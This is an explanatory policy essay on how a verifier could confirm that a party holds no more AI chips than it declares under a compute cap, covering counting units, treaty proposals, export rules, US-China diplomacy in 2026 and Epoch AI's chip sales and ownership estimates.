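# Checking That a Party Holds No More AI Chips Than It Declares

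## What a declared chip total is, and why its upper limit is hard to check

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network connections. A cluster is a group of chips that one owner uses together, and a data center can house several.

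AI chips differ a lot in speed, so a plain count is a poor measure of computing power. The usual remedy is to convert the count into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. For example, 300,000 chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 are 150,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement to limit computing power would probably set its limit in a unit like this and require each party to report its total. Inspectors can count the reported chips fairly easily. Confirming that the party owns no others is much harder, and nobody has yet shown how to do it for a whole country or a large company.

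### Why count chips

A treaty could in principle limit any input to AI, not only chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), compares the inputs by how specialized they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. Datasets and algorithms take up almost none, so a party could hide them anywhere. Power plants are hard to hide, but factories and households also use electricity, and tracing a plant's output to every user is difficult. Some data centers consume a lot of water and others hardly any. High-end chips do reasonably well on both properties because they are fairly specialized and a frontier AI project needs thousands of them, in large buildings that draw a great deal of power.

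AI chips also come from few companies, so a verifier has few sets of sales records to examine. But the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*. It expects the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent. An American verifier counting China's new chips would therefore depend mostly on records held by Chinese companies.

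A cap on chips restricts weather models and drug research along with dangerous AI systems. Baker and colleagues treat limits on making and acquiring AI hardware as an option with significant downsides, for when societies need more time to prepare defenses. A fixed cap also becomes less effective over time. H100-equivalents adjust for faster chips but not for better algorithms, so the same permitted total can produce a more capable model each year.

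### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A party's stock is all the AI chips it holds on a given date, whether they are running or in storage. Its declared total is the number of chips it reports holding, and its undeclared stock is the chips it holds but does not report. The verifier is the state or body that checks the declared total, and the inspected party is the party it checks.

The inspected party can prove a lower bound on its stock by showing chips. If inspectors count 900,000 H100-equivalents, and nobody moved chips from one site to another between visits, the stock is at least 900,000. An upper bound is a number that the true stock does not exceed, stated with a level of confidence. Showing chips cannot prove an upper bound, because that requires evidence about places the inspected party has not shown.

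Suppose the cap is one million H100-equivalents, the declared total is 900,000, and the inspectors find every declared chip. The verifier must still establish that the party has no more than 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents. In general, if *C* is the cap, *D* the declared total and *U* the undeclared stock, the party complies when *D* + *U* ≤ *C*, so the verifier must show that *U* ≤ *C* − *D*. Visits to declared sites can establish *D*, but they reveal very little about *U* beyond any extra chips in those buildings. The margin for undeclared chips, *C* − *D*, shrinks as the declared total approaches the cap. If a party declares exactly the cap, the margin is zero, and the agreement needs some tolerance for error to be workable.

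Searching for hidden chips helps, but a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a hidden cluster exists, and runs a search that would find such a cluster half the time. If the search finds nothing, the verifier's estimate should fall to about 11 percent. If the search would succeed nine times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 2 percent. To know how far to lower its estimate, the verifier has to know the search's success rate, which depends on an opponent who may have chosen the hiding place with that search in mind.

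Certainty is therefore not on offer. Baker and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a verifier might settle for 90 percent confidence.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same asymmetry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, assesses whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete. A chip declaration is correct if the chips it lists are there, and complete if it leaves none out.

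Under a cap, a party has little to gain from listing chips it does not own, so the verifier's doubt is almost entirely about whether the list is complete. But if an agreement requires each party to cut its stock by, say, a third from a starting level, a party could inflate the starting figure and then claim to have removed chips that never existed. The inspectors' initial count is therefore very important under that kind of agreement.

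The history of nuclear inspections gives reason to doubt that inspectors would find every undeclared chip. The IAEA has decades of practice and legal powers that no AI inspectorate has, yet Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

### The one subgoal that an ownership cap needs

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's pair of tests and adapted it to rules about how large AI projects are run. They consider "large" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. To confirm that a party is obeying such rules, a verifier would have to complete four subgoals:

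- **Accurate accounts of declared use.** The party really did the training or other computing that it says it did.
- **Compliance of declared use.** What it did was within the rules. A developer might honestly report a model that lacked a required approval.
- **No undeclared use of declared clusters.** The party is not running a secret project on chips that the verifier knows about.
- **No undeclared clusters.** The party has no hidden clusters that it could use for violations, whether inside known data centers or elsewhere. Large collections of chips scattered over many places count too.

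A party that means to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to get caught. The authors conclude that a verification regime is therefore roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. If a verifier would catch nine in ten of the other kinds of violation but only three in ten hidden clusters, its real detection rate is about three in ten.

An ownership cap makes this much simpler, because how a party uses its chips doesn't affect whether it owns too many. The verifier asks for declarations of ownership and then has to complete only the last subgoal, ruling out undeclared clusters. It doesn't need some of the least mature technology in the RAND paper, such as devices that tap the traffic between chips or methods for re-running parts of a training run to see whether the results match.

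Declaring ownership also makes cooperation easier than declaring use, which could expose a developer's models and algorithms. A declaration of ownership mostly describes data centers. A list of data centers could still help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

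Because this simplification leaves only one subgoal, the whole agreement depends on the verifier's ability to find hidden chips. The verifier can no longer detect a violation from a suspicious workload at a declared site.

### Why hidden clusters are hard to rule out

Baker and colleagues class satellite images and visits to suspicious buildings as supplements to other checks, because a determined party could put a data center underground, underwater or inside what appears to be another kind of facility. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller clusters. Five hundred rooms with 500 chips each hold 250,000 chips, and none of the rooms would have to stand out in satellite images. Concealment does have drawbacks. Few companies know how to build underwater data centers, for example, so a party that hired one would be sharing its secret with outsiders.

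A verifier could instead track the chips themselves, by checking the location and owner of random samples from manufacture to destruction. This unbroken record is called a chain of custody. It does not depend on the size or appearance of the building where a chip ends up, so it is attractive for detecting scattered clusters. Its weak point is the chips that buyers already have. The RAND paper cites an estimate that put Nvidia's H100 shipments at half a million in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Under an agreement signed now, verifiers would have to reconstruct the history of all those chips and of every later model.

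Some researchers have proposed tamper-proof chips that stop working unless a permit is regularly renewed, which would make a hidden cluster useless to its owner. This would be a strong remedy if it worked, but making the chips tamper-proof poses major technical problems. Verifiers would also still have to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps older clusters built without such chips, probably using informants, intelligence and satellite images.

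The remaining source of evidence is people. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of staff, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work the methods closest to ready. But they call the effectiveness of these methods unclear, because a state could involve only a small group of loyal, closely watched employees in a violation.

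An ownership cap is harder to check because it also counts chips in storage. A warehouse of unplugged chips draws no power, gives off no heat and may employ only a few guards, so it lacks most of the signs that would reveal a working cluster. A verifier might reasonably worry less about stored chips, because they do no computing and lose value as newer ones appear. But they could still give a party a head start if it left the agreement.

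The RAND paper is optimistic overall, arguing that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence if research makes significant progress. It draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and had not gone through formal peer review. Nobody has yet tried such verification on a real stock of chips.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No agreement in force appears to require a government or company to declare a chip total. This is an inference from published accounts of existing arrangements, which describe other commitments but never mention such a requirement.

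The most relevant arrangements are between the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two sides largely left chips out, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that his side had excluded export controls bearing on national security from negotiation, The Korea Times reported. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, by contrast, Chinese officials had said that progress on AI safety depended on Washington unwinding its chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials. Separating the two subjects has probably made it easier to talk about safety, but it has also kept the safety talks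 from covering the hardware that a cap would limit.

The incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US,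 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the meeting.

Other recent arrangements do not fill the gap. In November the United States and nine partner countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, which commits them to work together against theft and smuggling. The White House also has an accord with six companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI. The accord's current milestones concern outside auditors, board committees and internal controls on models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Perhaps the closest thing to a chip limit is Beijing's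 rule on Nvidia's H200, which lets a small number of Chinese companies buy capped quantities. But this is one government restricting purchases at home, and no foreign inspector checks the result.

The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, researchers have time to develop and test verification methods, but the stock of chips with no recorded history will keep growing in the meantime.

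### The verifier's steps

A verifier who had to check a declared total would need to:

1. Settle which chips count and how many it can afford to miss.
2. Estimate the party's total from production and sales records.
3. Trace the chips that manufacturers have already sold.
4. Inspect the declared sites.
5. Track new chips from factory to data center.
6. Search for undeclared data centers.
7. Seek out whistleblowers, interview staff and draw on intelligence.
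8. Weigh the evidence together and state an upper bound, with a level of confidence.

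## Deciding which chips count and how many may be missed

A declared total has no clear meaning until the parties agree which chips it covers, how to add up different models, what date it applies to, and whether a party "holds" the chips it rents. Any gap in these definitions lets a party declare a lower total without hiding any chips. The parties must also decide how large an undeclared stock they could tolerate, because that determines how thorough every later check must be.

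### Which chips

US export controls already sort chips by performance, so they offer a ready-made definition of which chips count. They use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main control category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more that also meet a condition on performance density. A TPP of 4,800 is about 30 percent of an H100's, and Nvidia's A100, from 2020, falls just above it.

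Chips that fall outside the definition can still do AI work. If a gaming graphics card has a tenth of the computing power of an H100 and isn't covered, a million of them would add up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But an agreement that covered gaming cards would have to deal with millions of private owners, and the cards would be slow and awkward to link together for a large training run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) exclude consumer cards and ordinary processors from their analysis of AI agreements and leave open whether a party could use them for a violation. They warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could make consumer cards more useful.

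Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft treaty therefore covers any group of chips that could train or run AI and has enough combined computing power. This includes old and repurposed hardware in large clusters. But it is an awkward basis for a national total, because the same card would count in a data center but not in a home computer. For an ownership cap, this kind of definition probably works best as a backup to a performance threshold for individual chips, covering large groups of chips that fall below the threshold.

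Broken chips need a rule too, or a party could write off working chips as scrap. Scher and colleagues would keep counting defective and surplus chips until inspectors had certified their destruction.

### The unit and the date

Scher and colleagues chose H100-equivalents, which measure speed, because they consider speed the most relevant property of a chip. Memory also matters in training, so their draft separately limits the memory in a cluster.

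The parties would need a fixed conversion table covering every chip model. Suppose a party has 300,000 chips of a domestic design and rates each at 0.5 H100-equivalents, while the verifier estimates 0.6 from its own tests. Their totals then differ by 30,000 H100-equivalents, even though they agree on the number of chips.

The counting date matters because stocks grow quickly and chips move. Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the chips' type, quantity, location and, where available, serial numbers. Each party would have to update its register at least every 90 days. If a party adds 20,000 H100-equivalents a month, a 90-day-old total is about 60,000 too low. Chips in transit on the counting date could appear in two parties' totals or in neither, so the draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and allows inspectors to observe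 it.

### Owned, hosted and rented chips

A company can use thousands of chips without owning any, by renting computing time in someone else's data center. In the mid-2020s, US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. Demand rose in neighboring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

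The uncertainty arose because a US rule of October 2023 restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China without specifying whether this included computing time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. The US government now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered rentals. A treaty that left "holds" undefined could easily lead to the same argument between governments.

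The new US position is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, with public comments open for 60 days. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP. At 15,824 TPP per H100, that is about 758 chips, close to the estimate of 750 that UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* attributes to TechCrunch.

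Several details of the rule would be useful in a treaty:

- The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers, so a customer can't avoid it by renting 500 H100s in each of two connected buildings.
- Access through an intermediary counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). So does a later change of use: the operator of a data center needs authorization before it turns over chips it already has to a restricted customer.
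- The rule also reaches customers that train models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule depends heavily on suppliers and data centers knowing who their customers are. If a data center won't provide information about its customers, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. A treaty verifier would need similar records, because an inspector who visits every building a party owns will not see the chips it rents abroad.

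Suppose a Singaporean company owns 50,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese developer. The chips count toward Singapore's total if they are assigned by ownership, Malaysia's if by location, and China's if by access. If the three countries used different tests, the chips might not appear in any total.

Scher and colleagues assign chips by location, so each party registers the clusters in its jurisdiction. This makes inspections easier because the party that declares the chips can also let inspectors into the building. It fails if the host country is outside the agreement, although the draft includes a presumption against selling chips to such countries, which is meant to prevent this. It would be safer for each party to list the chips it owns, hosts and rents, and for the agreement to specify which of them count toward the cap. The verifier could then compare one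 country's list of rentals with another's list of hosted chips. Rented capacity can change daily, so the parties would also have to choose whether to declare an average or a peak.

### The limits in published proposals

Proposals for AI agreements use two measures with confusingly similar names. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the total arithmetic in a job such as a training run, and FLOP per second is the rate at which hardware does that arithmetic. A cap on chips limits the rate but not the total, because a small cluster can complete a large training run if it has enough time.

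Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four set numerical limits. These four are by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre's *Example implementation of a gate closure*, in Keep the Future Human, limits training to 10²⁷ FLOP and running AI to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The table converts rates into H100-equivalents, assuming 16-bit operations.

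| Proposal | Training run banned above | Monitoring or license required above | Rate banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | not specified |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not specified | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000) |

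The limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the scale of models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and too high a limit could be disastrous. They base the 16-chip threshold on this limit, calculating that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would affect few hobbyists. They concede that clusters this small would be hard to find.

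A reporting threshold affects what a declared total leaves out, even though none of these thresholds caps a country's whole stock. With a threshold of 16, a party could legally leave 100,000 H100-equivalents off its register by keeping them in 6,250 groups of 16. With a threshold of 1,000, it would need only 100 groups. Scher and colleagues would forbid parties to split up clusters to avoid registration, but a verifier would still have to detect the split. An ownership cap should therefore also cover chips below the reporting threshold, at least through sales records.

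### How many missing chips would matter

Suppose a party declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, a figure meant to cover all the chips it owns, at home or abroad. The verifier wants to rule out a further 100,000 undeclared. How much a stock of that size would matter depends on the agreement's purpose.

Under a loose cap of, say, 2,000,000, the margin for undeclared chips is 1,000,000, so another 100,000 would make no difference to compliance.

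Missed chips matter far more when an agreement requires a deep cut. Suppose two rivals with equal stocks agree to destroy 90 percent of their chips, but inspectors never counted 5 percent of one rival's stock. For every 100 chips it had, that rival keeps 9.5 of the 95 that were counted and all 5 that were not. It ends up with 14.5 percent of its original stock instead of the intended 10, which is 45 percent more chips than its honest rival has.

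If *e* is the uncounted share of a party's true stock and *c* is the share to be destroyed, the party keeps a fraction (1 − *c*) + *ce* of its true stock. The excess, as a proportion of the intended amount, is *ce* / (1 − *c*). With 5 percent uncounted, the excess is 5 percent after a cut of 50 percent, 45 percent after a cut of 90 percent, and 495 percent after a cut of 99 percent. A party that declared 1,000,000 chips and hid 100,000 would have 200,000 after a 90 percent cut, twice its allowance. The parties would therefore need a much more accurate count before a deep cut than before a freeze.

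These calculations focus on the balance of chips between rivals. Scher and colleagues are more worried about a secret training run, and argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If inspectors monitor how a party uses its declared chips, only the undeclared ones are available for a banned project, and it makes little difference whether those are 1 percent or 10 percent of the stock.

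### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA uses two standards to answer a similar question about nuclear material. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. They are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

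There is no agreed equivalent for chips. A natural candidate is the number of chips that could complete a banned training run before the verifier was likely to detect them. If *F* is the size of the run in FLOP, *r* the useful rate of one chip in FLOP per second, and *t* the time available in seconds, the number is *N* = *F* / (*rt*). On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. This gives the following numbers of H100s:

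| Banned training run | To finish in 90 days | To finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 130,000 | 32,000 |

A verifier that can rule out 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents would therefore provide some protection under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, since that many chips would need almost four months to reach it. It would provide essentially none under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same chips could reach in about three hours. These rough figures assume that the party could make the chips work together efficiently.

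The comparison with nuclear material fails in two ways. First, the IAEA's quantities are based on the physics of a chain reaction, whereas the size of a dangerous training run is a guess. Second, chips are reusable, so a party with half the necessary chips can finish the run in twice the time, while a state with half the plutonium for a bomb gains nothing by waiting. For chips, quantity and timeliness are therefore a single standard, because the longer the verifier takes to detect undeclared chips, the fewer it can safely miss.

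### Why the tolerable error shrinks

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the significant quantity would fall at the same rate. A tolerance of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. In the example, the verifier would initially have to rule out an undeclared stock equal to 10 percent of the declared total, but after three years it would have to rule out one equal to 0.4 percent. Smaller clusters are also harder to find.

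Progress may be less regular than that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A verifier might get no warning of another such advance. Their draft therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as training, a measure they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. Without that restriction, the parties would have to lower the tolerance every year or build in a margin at the start. If the historical trend continued, they would have to start with a tolerance 27 times smaller than the one that seemed safe on the first day to stay below the significant quantity for three years.

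## Estimating the total from production and sales

Before visiting any building, a verifier can estimate a party's stock from the records of the companies that make, sell and buy AI chips. It would draw up a balance:

*book stock* = opening stock + chips made and bought − chips sold − chips broken and retired

For a country, "bought" and "sold" mean imports and exports, since a sale between two domestic companies leaves the total unchanged. The verifier then subtracts the number of chips inspectors have counted from the total in the books. If the books show 1,100,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors have counted 1,000,000, the difference of 100,000 is either hidden chips or a mistake in the books.

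The opening stock is easy to overlook. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to the *Methodology* for chip sales data from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. About 10,000 chips therefore went into storage. The growth rates in Cambricon's annual report imply that in 2024 it made about 25,000 chips but sold about 39,000. Epoch thinks the extra 14,000 were small chips for devices outside data centers, but if both figures cover the whole product range, as they appear to, at least 14,000 of the chips sold in 2024 came from earlier years' production. A verifier that assumed an opening stock of zero for 2024 would have calculated that Cambricon sold more chips than it had.

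### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors use the same balance. They call the gap between the books and the physical count "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or solution, the gap is almost never zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the expected measurement error, and investigate if the gap is much larger. At a site that holds only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero, so any gap needs an explanation.

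Chips can be counted, and many have serial numbers. A verifier that had and trusted every manufacturer's ledger could in principle reduce the gap to a list of missing serial numbers. Outsiders don't have the ledgers, so they infer the number of chips from revenue and prices, which brings back the kind of error that nuclear inspectors expect with powders. Nuclear inspectors also start each period from a physical count, but nobody has ever counted a country's opening stock of chips.

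### Epoch AI's count of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year. This is the closest thing to a public balance for the whole world. The estimate covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, with a different method for each.

For Nvidia, Epoch starts with the revenue that the company reports each quarter from AI computing products. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. Much of the uncertainty comes from the price. Epoch puts the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 between $22,000 and $30,000, so $10 billion of sales could represent 333,000 to 455,000 chips.

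Google designs its own TPUs and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch takes Broadcom's AI revenue, subtracts revenue from networking equipment and other customers, and divides the rest by a price it estimates from production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For the latest TPU in the model, that price ranges from $9,800 to $14,700.

Companies have occasionally disclosed totals that Epoch could compare with its own estimates. The Nvidia figures below come from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and leave out sales to China. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is the generation after it.

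| Chips | Epoch's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to about the end of 2025 | 2.5 million (first estimate) | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

The two Nvidia errors nearly cancel in the number of chips (6.8 million against 7 million), but less so in computing power, because a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Epoch's estimate of computing power is about 7 percent too low, which is still impressive for work from public sources.

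The Trainium2 estimate was much worse. Epoch had relied on evidence about Amazon's data centers and on analysts' reports. In the January 2026 data accompanying its *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, Epoch wrote that it was "relatively confident" that shipments had passed 2 million. A few weeks later, Amazon gave its figure of just over 1.4 million, and Epoch adopted it. A verifier should therefore be cautious about stated confidence levels when nobody has checked the estimate against a company's own count.

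In most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top is about twice the bottom. Those intervals mostly apply to one chip model in one quarter, and the total should be more certain because some errors cancel. But if Epoch's price for the H100 is off by 10 percent, it is probably off in every quarter, and adding up more quarters doesn't cancel that error.

The count starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others, does not subtract retired chips, and leaves out smaller makers, which Epoch believes account for less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

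The total also depends on the unit used to count chips. Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their speed on 8-bit numbers. In its January 2026 data, Nvidia's 2024 sales of the H20, a slowed-down model for the Chinese market, were about 963,000 chips but only 144,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon's main chip counts as 0.26 of an H100 on Epoch's 8-bit measure, but about 0.35 on reported 16-bit speeds. A treaty that used 16-bit speeds would therefore raise Cambricon's share of the total by about a third.

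### Who owns them

Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together have just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips.

These holdings are mostly estimated from shares of revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data explains that Nvidia regularly tells investors what proportion of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. It then assigns each company a similar share of the chips, increased slightly because large customers pay less per chip. Epoch has more direct evidence for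 two other owners. It estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, holds about 550,000 H100-equivalents, based on the capacity of its data centers, and that the cloud company CoreWeave holds about 852,000, based mainly on its published chip counts and power capacity.

Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on the same data, write that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

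According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the five large companies held 14.3 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71 percent. Adding xAI and CoreWeave brings this to 15.7 million. For most of this total, Epoch estimated holdings by dividing up revenue and did not trace chips to their owners.

An inspector could not check a party's declared total against these figures. Epoch assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and does not estimate which country they are in. It leaves out the manufacturers' unsold inventory, which at Nvidia was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. It also counts a chip as sold when the designer books the revenue, which may be when the chip reaches a server assembler. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, only about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, according to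 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, mostly for ordinary reasons, and a party could hide a lot of chips among them.

### Whether the remainder limits a hidden cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could also trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

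This is an upper bound only if the total and the named owners' holdings are both accurate. If the true total is 10 percent higher and the extra chips went to unknown buyers, the unaccounted stock is 3 million H100-equivalents. If the total is right but the named owners hold 10 percent less than Epoch estimates, the unaccounted stock is 2.6 million. The smaller chipmakers that Epoch leaves out could add as many as 2.2 million more.

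Epoch's method may also make the remainder look more stable than it is. Because the method calculates most holdings as shares of estimated sales, an error in a chip's price moves the total and the holdings in the same direction. The Trainium2 correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents from both the world total and Amazon's holdings, so the remainder didn't change. But any chips that a manufacturer sold off the books, which are the ones a verifier most needs to find, would appear in neither figure.

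A more basic problem is that knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Google could put a million H100-equivalents in a secret building without changing any number in Epoch's data, and the Chinese companies could do the same with the 1.12 million attributed to them. Under an agreement between states, the companies with known holdings belong to the parties under inspection, so the verifier cannot rule out that they are hiding chips. The argument applies better to a secretive buyer outside the known companies, though it still depends on accurate totals.

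A sounder limit on the number of hidden chips would be an upper bound on the book stock, minus only the chips that inspectors had physically counted. Before the first inspection, the limit would equal that entire upper bound.

These figures also stop at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a tenth of the computing power that all the companies in the count had sold by the end of 2025.

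### Chips made in China

An American verifier would be least sure about Chinese production. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese customers have officially bought 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia since 2022. Epoch also estimates that Huawei produced about 710,000 in 2024 and 2025, so nearly two thirds of China's counted stock comes from a company that doesn't publish its output.

The published estimates for 2025 differ widely. Epoch AI compares figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. The 910B and 910C are Huawei's main AI chips. The last column converts them to H100s at Epoch's rates, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

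| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of all types | | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Bloomberg's figure for the 910C is less than half of SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's chip counts differ by only 15 percent, but their estimates of computing power differ by more than 40 percent because they disagree about how many of the chips were the faster model. Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work it considers much more detailed. Its 90 percent interval, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, excludes Bernstein's estimate, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

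The Commerce Department's low figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's computing, and Huawei relied on dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until the United States tightened its export controls. It also imported high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the die. Because Huawei can draw on stockpiles of these parts, the number of chips it finishes in a year doesn't depend only on what Chinese factories make that year.

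Huawei's 910C contains two dies. If Huawei had a million TSMC dies in storage, it could assemble 500,000 910C chips, equivalent to about 385,000 H100s, without a Chinese factory making any new dies. A verifier who estimated output from the capacity of Chinese factories would miss all of these chips. The verifier would need a separate balance for dies, with its own opening stock, and another for memory.

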